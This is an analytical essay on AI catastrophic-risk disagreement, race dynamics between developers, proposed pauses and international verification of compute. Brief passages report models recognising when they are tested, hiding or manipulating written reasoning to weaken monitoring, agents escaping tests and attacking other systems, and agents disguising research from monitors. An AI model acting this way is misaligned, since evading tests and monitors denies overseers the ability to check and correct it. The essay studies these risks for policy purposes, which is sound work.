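One pair is Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun argues that AI will improve gradually and that people will have AI assistants to protect them from hostile AI, much as a spam filter blocks unwanted email. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because complex software would have to stay free of errors forever. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether safety work can keep pace and whether people could recover from a failure.

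The method has limits. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and across all topics, the AI models had to fill in at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, Koçak and colleagues label as factual the question of whether defences have always caught up with new technologies in a way that applies to irreversible disasters, but only the historical part of that question is a matter of fact.

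That question is about how to reason without a precedent, and it probably explains more of the disagreement than any missing fact. Forecasters like to start from how often similar things have happened, but they first have to decide what counts as similar. The choice greatly changes the result of Laplace's rule, which Yudkowsky used for coins. If AI is like 50 earlier technologies that people feared and that did not end civilisation, the rule gives 1/52, or about 2%. If it is like the one case of humans becoming more capable than chimpanzees, which left chimpanzees without control of their future, the rule gives 2/3. Neither number deserves much trust. Carlsmith has some sympathy for the more sceptical comparison, because he suspects that detailed visions of the future like his are usually wrong.

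Differences in values explain some of the disagreement, though less than one might expect. Carlsmith and the superforecasters could agree on every event up to 2070 and still disagree about whether the result was a catastrophe. Someone who thinks AI systems might create a good future without people in charge will give a lower probability of catastrophe than someone who doesn't, even if both expect the same events.

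### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

People who worry about AI are more likely to study the risk, attend events about it and answer questionnaires. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example. Before the event, at Harvard, audience members answered a question very like the one from the 2023 survey, and their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to meetups of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a grave danger. Carlsmith says that he and the friends and colleagues he discusses the subject with are heavily selected for concern.

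Money and reputation could bias people in either direction. Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed thought that companies exaggerate what AI will soon do because they depend on investors. A company that warns its product may become powerful enough to take over the world is also advertising that product. But the company also has a reason to call the danger manageable, since governments might otherwise restrict it. Safety organisations have a reason to stress the danger, because they raise money from people who are worried about it.

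Academics mostly face pressure to be sceptical. One doctoral student said that those who bring up an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics feared for their funding. Superforecasters probably have less at stake in AI than any of these groups. But nobody can win a forecasting contest by correctly predicting human extinction, and superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that were settled within a few years.

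## Why would keeping control take urgent collective action?

People who call for collective action argue that no company or country can keep AI under control through its own restraint while others race ahead, even if it trains its models more slowly, tests them for longer and stops when something looks wrong. They also think the action is urgent, because if everyone waits for proof of the danger, the proof may come too late.

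Action might need to be urgent or collective without needing to be both. If dangerous systems were decades away, developers might need an agreement but have plenty of time to reach one. If one company were far ahead, action might be urgent, but that company could take it alone.

### Two developers and one prize

Suppose two companies, A and B, are developing similar AI, and each can either be cautious or race. The illustrative numbers below show what each outcome is worth, first to A and then to B.

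| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| A races | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

Both companies prefer joint caution to a joint race, in which they spend more and release worse products. But if B is cautious, A gets 8 by racing and only 6 by being cautious. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and only 2 by being cautious. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 4 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a company that was sure its rival would be cautious would still gain by racing.

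This table leaves out the danger of losing control. Suppose each company that races has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing. A company that races alone now gets, on average, 70% of 8, or 5.6. If both race, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so each gets, on average, 49% of 4, or 1.96.

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 6, 6 | 1.4, 5.6 |
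| A races | 5.6, 1.4 | 1.96, 1.96 |

A now does best by being cautious if B is, though it still does best by racing if B races. The only reason left to race is the fear that the other company will. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race between states to build superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does. Joint caution and a joint race are both stable, since neither side can gain by changing course alone.

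How much trust does caution require? If A thinks B will be cautious with probability p, caution is the better choice when

6p + 1.4(1 − p) > 5.6p + 1.96(1 − p),

which means when p is above 58%. If each racer's chance of causing a disaster were 40%, a p of 17% would be enough. Above 50%, caution would be best whatever the other company did, and below 25% the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

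However, the companies act on their own estimates of the risk. A company that puts its own chance of disaster at 1% will behave as in the first table, even if the true figure is 30%. So the disagreement among experts about how dangerous AI is also affects how easily developers can cooperate.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) offers some encouragement. Anything that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a trust dilemma (which the paper calls a stag hunt), and companies that deal with each other repeatedly can reward cooperation and punish betrayal. But this works only if they will deal with each other again, and if the winner of the race could dominate its rivals for good, they would have no chance to punish it.

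### Racing to the Precipice

Real developers decide how much safety to give up for speed, not just whether to be cautious or race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that decision for n teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

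Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it also runs an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. These balance when

s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

When the enmity between teams (e) and the importance of skill relative to cutting corners (μ) are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and reduces it to 60% for five. The risk also falls as skill becomes more important relative to cutting corners.

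Surprisingly, information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If the two teams with full enmity learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. A leader that knows its rivals' capabilities takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so a team that is 0.2 ahead in capability chooses a safety level of 0.2.

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model also assumes that safety work always slows a company down, which isn't quite true. Pachocki notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that came out of alignment work, was key to training the first AI assistants. Such research helps a company compete, so the company doesn't need an agreement to do it. The model applies to precautions that only slow a company down, such as another three months of testing.

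### Who stops first?

Knowing whether a rival has stopped is different from knowing how capable it is. *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia, describes two firms whose work gradually raises the risk of a disaster that would ruin both (summarised in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 468*). If the firms can monitor each other precisely enough, they always stop eventually, but each would prefer to stop second. The firm that stops first is betting that its rival is rational and will stop too when it finds out.

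The outcome depends on how much each firm trusts the other, meaning how likely it thinks the other is to be rational in this sense. With little trust, they race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster. With a great deal of trust, two rational firms almost never race forever. Greater transparency, meaning faster news about the other firm, helps a firm that stops first because its rival can respond sooner. But it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for its rival to stop. At moderate levels of trust, a little more transparency can therefore make an early stop harder, although much more makes it easier.

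In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The unsafe move also paid more immediately, but each one raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

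Players often chose the unsafe move even when the risk could reach 90%, and the 60% and 90% groups did not differ significantly. They were more likely to play unsafely just after their opponent had done so, and when they were falling behind. This suggests that danger to oneself encourages caution less than the second payoff table implies. The evidence is fairly weak, because the researchers looked for these patterns after their planned hypotheses had failed, and the risk in the game fell only on the player who took it. People playing a game may also behave differently from a company's board.

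### What companies say about stopping alone

The developers describe their situation in terms similar to the trust dilemma. Pachocki says that OpenAI pursues recursive self-improvement to stay at the frontier, but that he isn't claiming the field should collectively accelerate this research greatly. He believes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, points out that Pachocki called for a slowdown on the day OpenAI reported how heavily its researchers now rely on agents.

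Anthropic says one company could pause immediately, but this would achieve much less than a joint pause because "it would change who the front-runner is". It expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It also warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it simply let the least cautious developers catch up.

Statements like these are easy to make, because a company that promises to stop when others do doesn't have to change anything until they stop. They also give a company an excuse to carry on. But one company's restraint can still reduce the risk. In the second table, the chance of disaster is 51% if both companies race and 30% if only one does. A company with a lead can also use some of it to work on safety. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind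 the best closed ones. If that holds, a leader could take several weeks longer over its tests without losing its place.

But it couldn't stop for two years, and 30% is still an enormous risk. So restraint alone won't keep AI under control if other companies that are nearly as capable and no more careful would continue the dangerous work.

Governments face a similar problem. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, with only money and physical limits holding them back. According to Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, any proposal to slow down meets the objection that "they" will rush ahead. In the United States "they" means China, in China it means the United States, and in Europe or India it means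 both. A government can solve the problem among companies in its own country by imposing a rule on all of them, but it can't impose that rule abroad.

### Why waiting for proof may be too late

Legislators have to agree on what they are regulating before they can pass a law. The government then has to hire inspectors who understand the technology, and companies need time to comply or to challenge the rules in court. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and ChatGPT appeared before the Act came into force in August 2024. Treaties are usually slower, because each side also wants a way to check that the other is complying. Anthropic notes that inspection regimes for other technologies took decades to build, partly because the countries involved had to build trust as well as develop the equipment.

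If AI progress sped up sharply, a government's safeguards, like a developer's fixes, could be out of date by the time they were ready. Chan and colleagues therefore argue that governments must prepare measures before an intelligence explosion and put them into effect as evidence comes in. They write that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close".

They give other reasons besides speed. Companies use their newest systems internally first, so outsiders might not notice that an intelligence explosion had begun. Some defences also depend on physical work that AI can't speed up much. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each person. Whoever controlled the most advanced systems might by then be able to resist regulation, for example by using AI to persuade key officials.

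Chan and colleagues say "may" because they accept that AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it does at everything else, which would give society more time. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they consider an explosion far from certain.

However, the argument from timing doesn't need certainty. If a safeguard takes three years to build, governments could wait seven years before starting only if they knew the danger was at least ten years away. Nobody knows whether it is ten years away or two, and the evidence that would settle this may arrive less than three years before the danger does, too late to finish the safeguard.

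This is a stronger argument for preparing to slow AI down than for slowing it down now. Clark compares AI development to a car with an accelerator and no brake. Developing the ability to slow down would require much less sacrifice than actually slowing down. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. The American think tank IFP then found good evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but much less certainty about how far automation would speed up AI development and what risks it would bring. It still concluded that some preparation was warranted.

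### Capable AI for defence

Pachocki argues that people need smarter AI for defence, starting with computer security. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks there is only a short time to use the best ones to secure critical systems first. Later, people would need AI to stop rogue agents in real time and to invent new defences. A country that slowed its AI development while a hostile one didn't might be unable to protect itself.

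There is already evidence that AI can help defenders. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, but adds that patching them fast enough is now harder than finding them. A smarter model that finds more won't help much if nobody has time to fix them. In biology, where defence depends on factories and clinics, faster AI progress could help attackers more than defenders.

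Defenders also need better AI than the attackers have, however capable either side's AI is. A slowdown that held back both equally would roughly preserve the balance and give people more time to install patches and stockpile vaccines, but one that held back only the defenders would be dangerous. The defence argument is therefore a strong objection to stopping alone but a much weaker one to stopping together, unless a capable attacker would ignore the agreement. It also assumes that the defensive AI is under control, which Pachocki acknowledges by asking for "powerful, aligned AI".

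### Early rules and emergency powers

Governments that write rules before they understand a technology may address the wrong problem. A rule written for the chatbots of 2022 would probably not have covered agents that leave one another messages on a hidden board. Bad rules can be hard to repeal once officials and companies have built their routines around them. Anthropic adds that a credible pause would need rules for what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, and nobody yet has much experience to base those choices on.

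This objection is much stronger against detailed technical rules than against a duty to report how much research is being done by AI. If a reporting rule requires the wrong figures, the government can require different ones the following year. The information would also help it write better rules later.

Emergency powers to halt AI research are a more serious worry. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed powers could let a government slow every company except one it favours. That company might then have the most powerful technology in the world, no competitors and an ally in government.

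But doing nothing could concentrate power as well. A company or state with millions of AI researchers might overtake all its rivals, and a largely automated state would be easier to seize. Which danger is greater depends on whether a court, a legislature or another body could overrule the people in charge of the brake, even in an emergency. Governments that improvise in a crisis tend to take more power than they need, which is another reason to settle the powers and their limits in advance.

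### Whom do the warnings serve?

Some of the loudest warnings come from people who build AI. Olson notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic helped write the paper on an intelligence explosion. Their companies might benefit from rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow.

The Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (Huxiu, 2026), roughly "We mustn't let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes scare us", makes this complaint about whole countries. It argues that a country that is behind will never catch up if it slows down, and it regards international coordination, outside audits and compulsory standards as ways of turning the leaders' position into law. It also accuses Pachocki of contradicting himself by saying both that OpenAI must be the fastest and that everyone should slow down, and predicts that only the first will happen.

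His position is consistent in a trust dilemma, where a company can sensibly race while others do and still prefer that everyone stop. A warning can also be true even if someone has a motive for giving it, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google and has warned about AI for years, co-wrote the paper too. Chan and colleagues also want the strictest reporting rules to apply to the companies with the most capable systems, which would burden the leading companies most.

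The complaint about lock-in is harder to answer, because a freeze does preserve the ranking of countries on the day it begins. Those behind would need something in return, perhaps access to the technology or a share of its benefits. Even mistaken suspicion can keep a race going. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms that don't trust each other race until disaster strikes. Similarly, a government that sees every call for restraint as a trick has little reason to stop.

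### Lives lost to delay

Nick Bostrom, who has warned about superintelligence for decades and co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, now makes the best-known case that delay does harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die of the disease.

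Suppose that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a well-aligned superintelligence would keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds. At that age, about 0.07% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If building superintelligence immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, it still raises average life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

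or x is below about 97%. This depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

That compares building it now with never building it. Waiting a while may be better than either, because safety research can reduce the risk. Suppose the risk of disaster starts at 20% and halves every year, and any given person has a 2.5% chance of dying in each year of waiting, the rate in Bostrom's models. A person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is 80% with an immediate launch, rises to about 90% after two or three years, and then falls. For most of the risks he considers, Bostrom also finds that the best delay is less than ten years.

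The yearly death rate he uses makes waiting look worse than it is, at least for short delays. He gets that rate by spreading 40 years of remaining life evenly, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. At this lower rate, the best delay in the example is about four years.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom raises more basic objections. Bostrom counts only people alive today, so his calculation leaves out the loss of all future generations. Haggstrom also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom acknowledges the first limitation. He cites his own earlier work showing that very long delays can be justified if future people count,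 and in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he says that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors.

Even if we count only people alive today, whether delaying superintelligence is worthwhile depends mostly on how dangerous one thinks AI is. If superintelligence would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, about 0.75% of humanity would die because of a year's delay, so the delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is less than a tenth of the risk for someone who puts it at 10%, but three quarters of it for someone who puts it at 1%, which is a lot to expect from one year's research. Superintelligence would surely take time to cure everything, and specialised medical AI might save many of the same people without it, so a delay would probably lead to fewer deaths than this estimate.

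In many of Bostrom's scenarios, developers should move quickly until they have the technology, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the real system. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. The pause would come when the rewards were closest and rivals might be only months behind, so a company would probably need them to pause as well.

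## What joint measures have been proposed, and could they work?

In March 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading developer stopped. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a nonbinding, one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war.

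A stronger appeal followed in October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). One signer stressed in Asia Times that this was not another call for a temporary pause. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts more than 50,000 signers, including five Nobel laureates. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, among the signers.

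This had support from people who agree on little else, but they did not say who would decide whether the two conditions had been met. The Forecasting Research Institute's worried and sceptical forecasters converged little, so scientific consensus could take a very long time.

### From reporting to a halt

More detailed proposals differ in how much AI development they would allow. Chan and colleagues would let companies continue under conditions, as would Pachocki. Anthropic has offered to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably do the same. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty, written at MIRI, that would restrict development more. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, recommends what it calls Plan A, a pause followed by slower, more open development.

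In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang propose relying on threats between states instead.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who would enforce it | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Rapid growth of automated AI research | Governments, helped by auditors or inspectors inside companies | Adequate safeguards |
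| Pachocki | Further scaling without enough confidence in safety | Auditors, government agencies or international bodies | Passing a mandatory safety bar |
| Anthropic | Development at all the leading companies | Undecided, but developers must be able to check one another | Terms still to be agreed |
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | A coalition led by the United States and China | Proven alignment methods and controls on misuse |
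| AI Futures Project | All new training at first, then secret research | The United States and China | Confidence that AI systems are aligned |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | A state's attempt to dominate others through AI | Rival states, by sabotage | The state giving up the attempt |

Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their models are improving, how they oversee internal systems and what goes wrong. Existing reporting rules either don't cover internal AI research adequately or don't specify what companies must measure. Governments could also put inspectors inside companies, as the US nuclear regulator does at power plants, or limit how much a model's capabilities may increase in a given period. But such a limit needs reliable tests, and models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

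Pachocki's safety bars have a similar weakness. OpenAI checks whether its alignment methods work mainly by monitoring the reasoning that models write down before they act. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable, partly because models can do more without writing their reasoning down and are better at manipulating what they do write. If developers had to demonstrate safety before continuing and nobody could measure it well enough, the bar would amount to a pause.

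### The arithmetic of a halt

The MIRI draft would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. New training runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal, and those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so training another model on that scale would be banned. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with a cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep it at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

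If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the limit in

10^24 / (16 × 10^15) ≈ 6 × 10^7 seconds,

or about two years. However, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall threefold every year. After six years they would have fallen by a factor of 3^6, or 729, and the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about a day.

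This is why Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better training methods, although they accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Their coalition would therefore pressure countries that refused to join, beginning with diplomacy and sanctions and going as far as disrupting their AI projects.

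Under the proposal, the halt would end only after alignment researchers had been solving problems successfully for years and experts agreed that the methods worked. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse, and any further development would take place in a project they monitored jointly. This might take decades, and people who might have benefited from better AI sooner would lose out.

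### Plan A and the fear of a broken treaty

The AI Futures Project doubts that a halt would last that long. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes its view that even a well-implemented complete halt could plausibly collapse within about a decade. The race would then resume, possibly at a worse time. A long halt would also give a secret project more time to succeed.

In Plan A, the United States and China declare their computing hardware, temporarily stop all new training and negotiate. Training then resumes, but companies must publish their algorithms and let others examine their models. They do not release the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a secret project could use them for its own research. In the scenario, these measures delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

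To discourage either side from breaking the agreement, China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its new ones in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy its own chips before the other could seize them. It's hard to imagine either government agreeing to put its most valuable computers within easy reach of its rival's army. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that if the chips survived, more data centres would speed up a renewed race.

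*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a more basic objection, that the plan explains in detail how governments would see what everyone was doing but not how they would decide what to allow. Under the plan, if one party disliked another's research, they would discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it. Two rival powers would need something firmer, such as a vote, an arbitrator or a rule for what happens when they disagree.

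### Threats instead of treaties

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states can restrain one another without a treaty. If a country seemed close to gaining a decisive advantage from AI, its rivals could sabotage that country's AI project with cyberattacks or, in an extreme case, bomb its data centres. The threat of such attacks should deter countries from trying. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

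Its advantage is that states don't have to trust one another. But it works only if a rival notices the project in time and recognises that it has gone too far. That is harder than detecting a missile launch, because a company might go from automating 26% of its research to automating 90% without any change visible from outside. A government that misread the signs could start a war over an ordinary data centre. And if two countries advanced at the same speed, perhaps neither would feel threatened enough to act, even if both were about to lose control of their systems.

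Chan and colleagues suggest that governments clarify in advance whether and how they would deter others from scaling up automated research. This might prevent some misunderstandings, but only if governments can find out what is happening in one another's laboratories.

### How inspectors would check a data centre

Large-scale AI is fairly easy to detect, because a data centre with 100,000 leading chips uses as much electricity as a small city. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that inspectors can measure computing power, and that few companies have enough of it to develop the most advanced systems.

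Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, build their checks around chips because electricity has too many other uses and an algorithm takes up too little space to find. Their methods are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

Suppose a company declares that a data centre with 10,000 chips spent June running an approved chatbot. Inspectors can repeat a random sample of the declared work on secure computers and see whether the results match. They can also test whether the model meets the rules. Then they compare the total declared work with the 300,000 chip-days of computing that the chips could supply in 30 days. If the declared work accounts for only 240,000, the company has to explain the other 60,000, which is equivalent to 2,000 chips running all month.

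Inspectors must also look for undeclared data centres. They can trace chip sales, study satellite images and follow up tips. This search matters because a government that wants to cheat will choose the violation that is hardest to detect. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, that government would hide a data centre and have a 30% chance of being caught.

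Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to carry out these checks:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence gathering

The last three could begin with relatively little preparation. The technical methods still need a lot of research and testing, and until that is done, a determined government could probably get around them. In principle, secure computers could check a company's models and code and report to inspectors only whether the company had complied, so the inspectors couldn't steal anything.

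In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) also finds workable ways to verify some agreements, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons. Governments are more likely to let foreign inspectors into a commercial data centre than inside a drone.

### Missiles were easier to count

The most common model for AI inspections is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. As *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains, each side told the other where its missiles were, and inspectors visited the declared sites to check. They mostly used simple methods such as counting and measuring. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) adds that inspectors also examined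 serial numbers and watched missiles being destroyed. Each side relied on satellites and spies to find secret sites.

Inspectors also permanently monitored the gates of some missile assembly plants. The same method could stop people from secretly moving AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that joint monitoring of data centre gates would be feasible in less than two years, because the existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough.

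The comparison works less well for what happens inside the building. The INF Treaty banned all missiles of the types it covered, so finding one proved a violation. A chip can remain in legal use, and nobody can tell from the outside whether it is being used to answer a customer's question or to design a better AI system. Inspectors could count missiles without learning much about how to build them, but to understand a training run they might need access to code that would be very valuable to a competitor.

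The treaty's history also shows that inspections can't keep countries in an agreement. The inspections ended in 2001, and the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verification under Plan A could likewise show that a rival is complying, but couldn't give either government a reason to stay in the agreement as technology and the balance of power change. He adds that the parties would still have to trust the inspectors, the equipment and the first declarations of who owned which chips.

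### Research that fits in a small room

Research into better training methods, whether by people or AI systems, is much harder to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with fewer than eight H100 chips or the equivalent. Few people own that much hardware, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

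Even a declared data centre could hide such research. If inspectors' measurements at the 10,000-chip site were accurate to within 5%, the work of 500 chips could go undetected. Plan A aims to cover about 99% of the world's AI computing power. If the world had 20 million leading chips, the remaining 1% would be 200,000 chips.

Automating AI research makes this worse because it looks much like any other use of AI agents. A large training run occupies many chips for months and produces a new model, whereas automated research can run on existing hardware with an existing model. Telling it apart from permitted work might require an automatic monitor that reads what the agents write. Scher warns that an agent or its user could disguise the research, and such monitoring doesn't cover chips that inspectors don't know about.

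Automation also reduces the number of people who might report a violation. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, not including people at Microsoft. If each had a 1% chance of reporting a secret project, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would report it is 1 − 0.99^287, or about 94%. If AI did most of the work and only ten people knew about the project, the chance would fall to about 10%. People would still have to build and maintain the data centre, but they might not know what it was for.

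Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a secret project would eventually need many more chips to test its ideas. Its researchers would be tempted to use a large, monitored data centre, where inspectors could check training code for unfamiliar methods. Scher considers these checks one of the most valuable safeguards, although they can't stop a project that has enough hidden chips to do without monitored ones.

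Making the research illegal would also discourage most companies and investors. Scher guesses that the total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. If AI had made each remaining researcher ten times as productive, 10% of the effort would maintain the old pace.

Governments could also reward whistleblowers. The US financial regulator pays them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also lists much more intrusive measures, including monitoring software on researchers' work computers, and warns that governments could use such powers for political repression.

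A secret project now needs chips and some of the people who can do the research, who number between a few thousand and tens of thousands. Once AI can do all the research, the project will need only chips and a capable model. An agreement would therefore be much easier to verify if it began before then. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their draft agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon. Since then, AI has taken over much more of the research at companies such as Anthropic.

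### What governments have agreed so far

The closest thing to a joint commitment is the declaration that the Élysée published on 9 November in *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text, in which the signers accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that about 50 people took part in the talks, in Paris or online. French President Emmanuel Macron said they supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

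Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised outside testing "where appropriate" and ways to shut down their systems. The call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak.

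The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Their absence matters more than the vague wording, because the MIRI draft and Plan A depend on those two countries. Anthropic's pledge to pause depends on other leading developers, including Google. Even if every signer kept every promise, no company would have to slow down. Shared alerts could still be a useful start on the reporting that Chan and colleagues want.

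The United Nations has the membership that the Paris Call lacks. Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) that on 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Arms control agreements usually take much longer, but countries could perhaps agree on definitions and a reporting system in that time. The secretary-general can't make them accept binding limits, and the United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution.

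The European Union does have binding powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined €1.5 billion, and losing access to the European market might cost it more.

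These powers come closest to Pachocki's idea of a safety bar that governments enforce, but they may not cover what a company does with a model before release. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and attacked other systems, some lawyers argued that a research exemption kept the law from applying to such tests, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). The Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. If the exemption applies, the Commission could block the sale of a dangerous model but might have little power over the automated research that produced it.

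### Evaluators inside the companies

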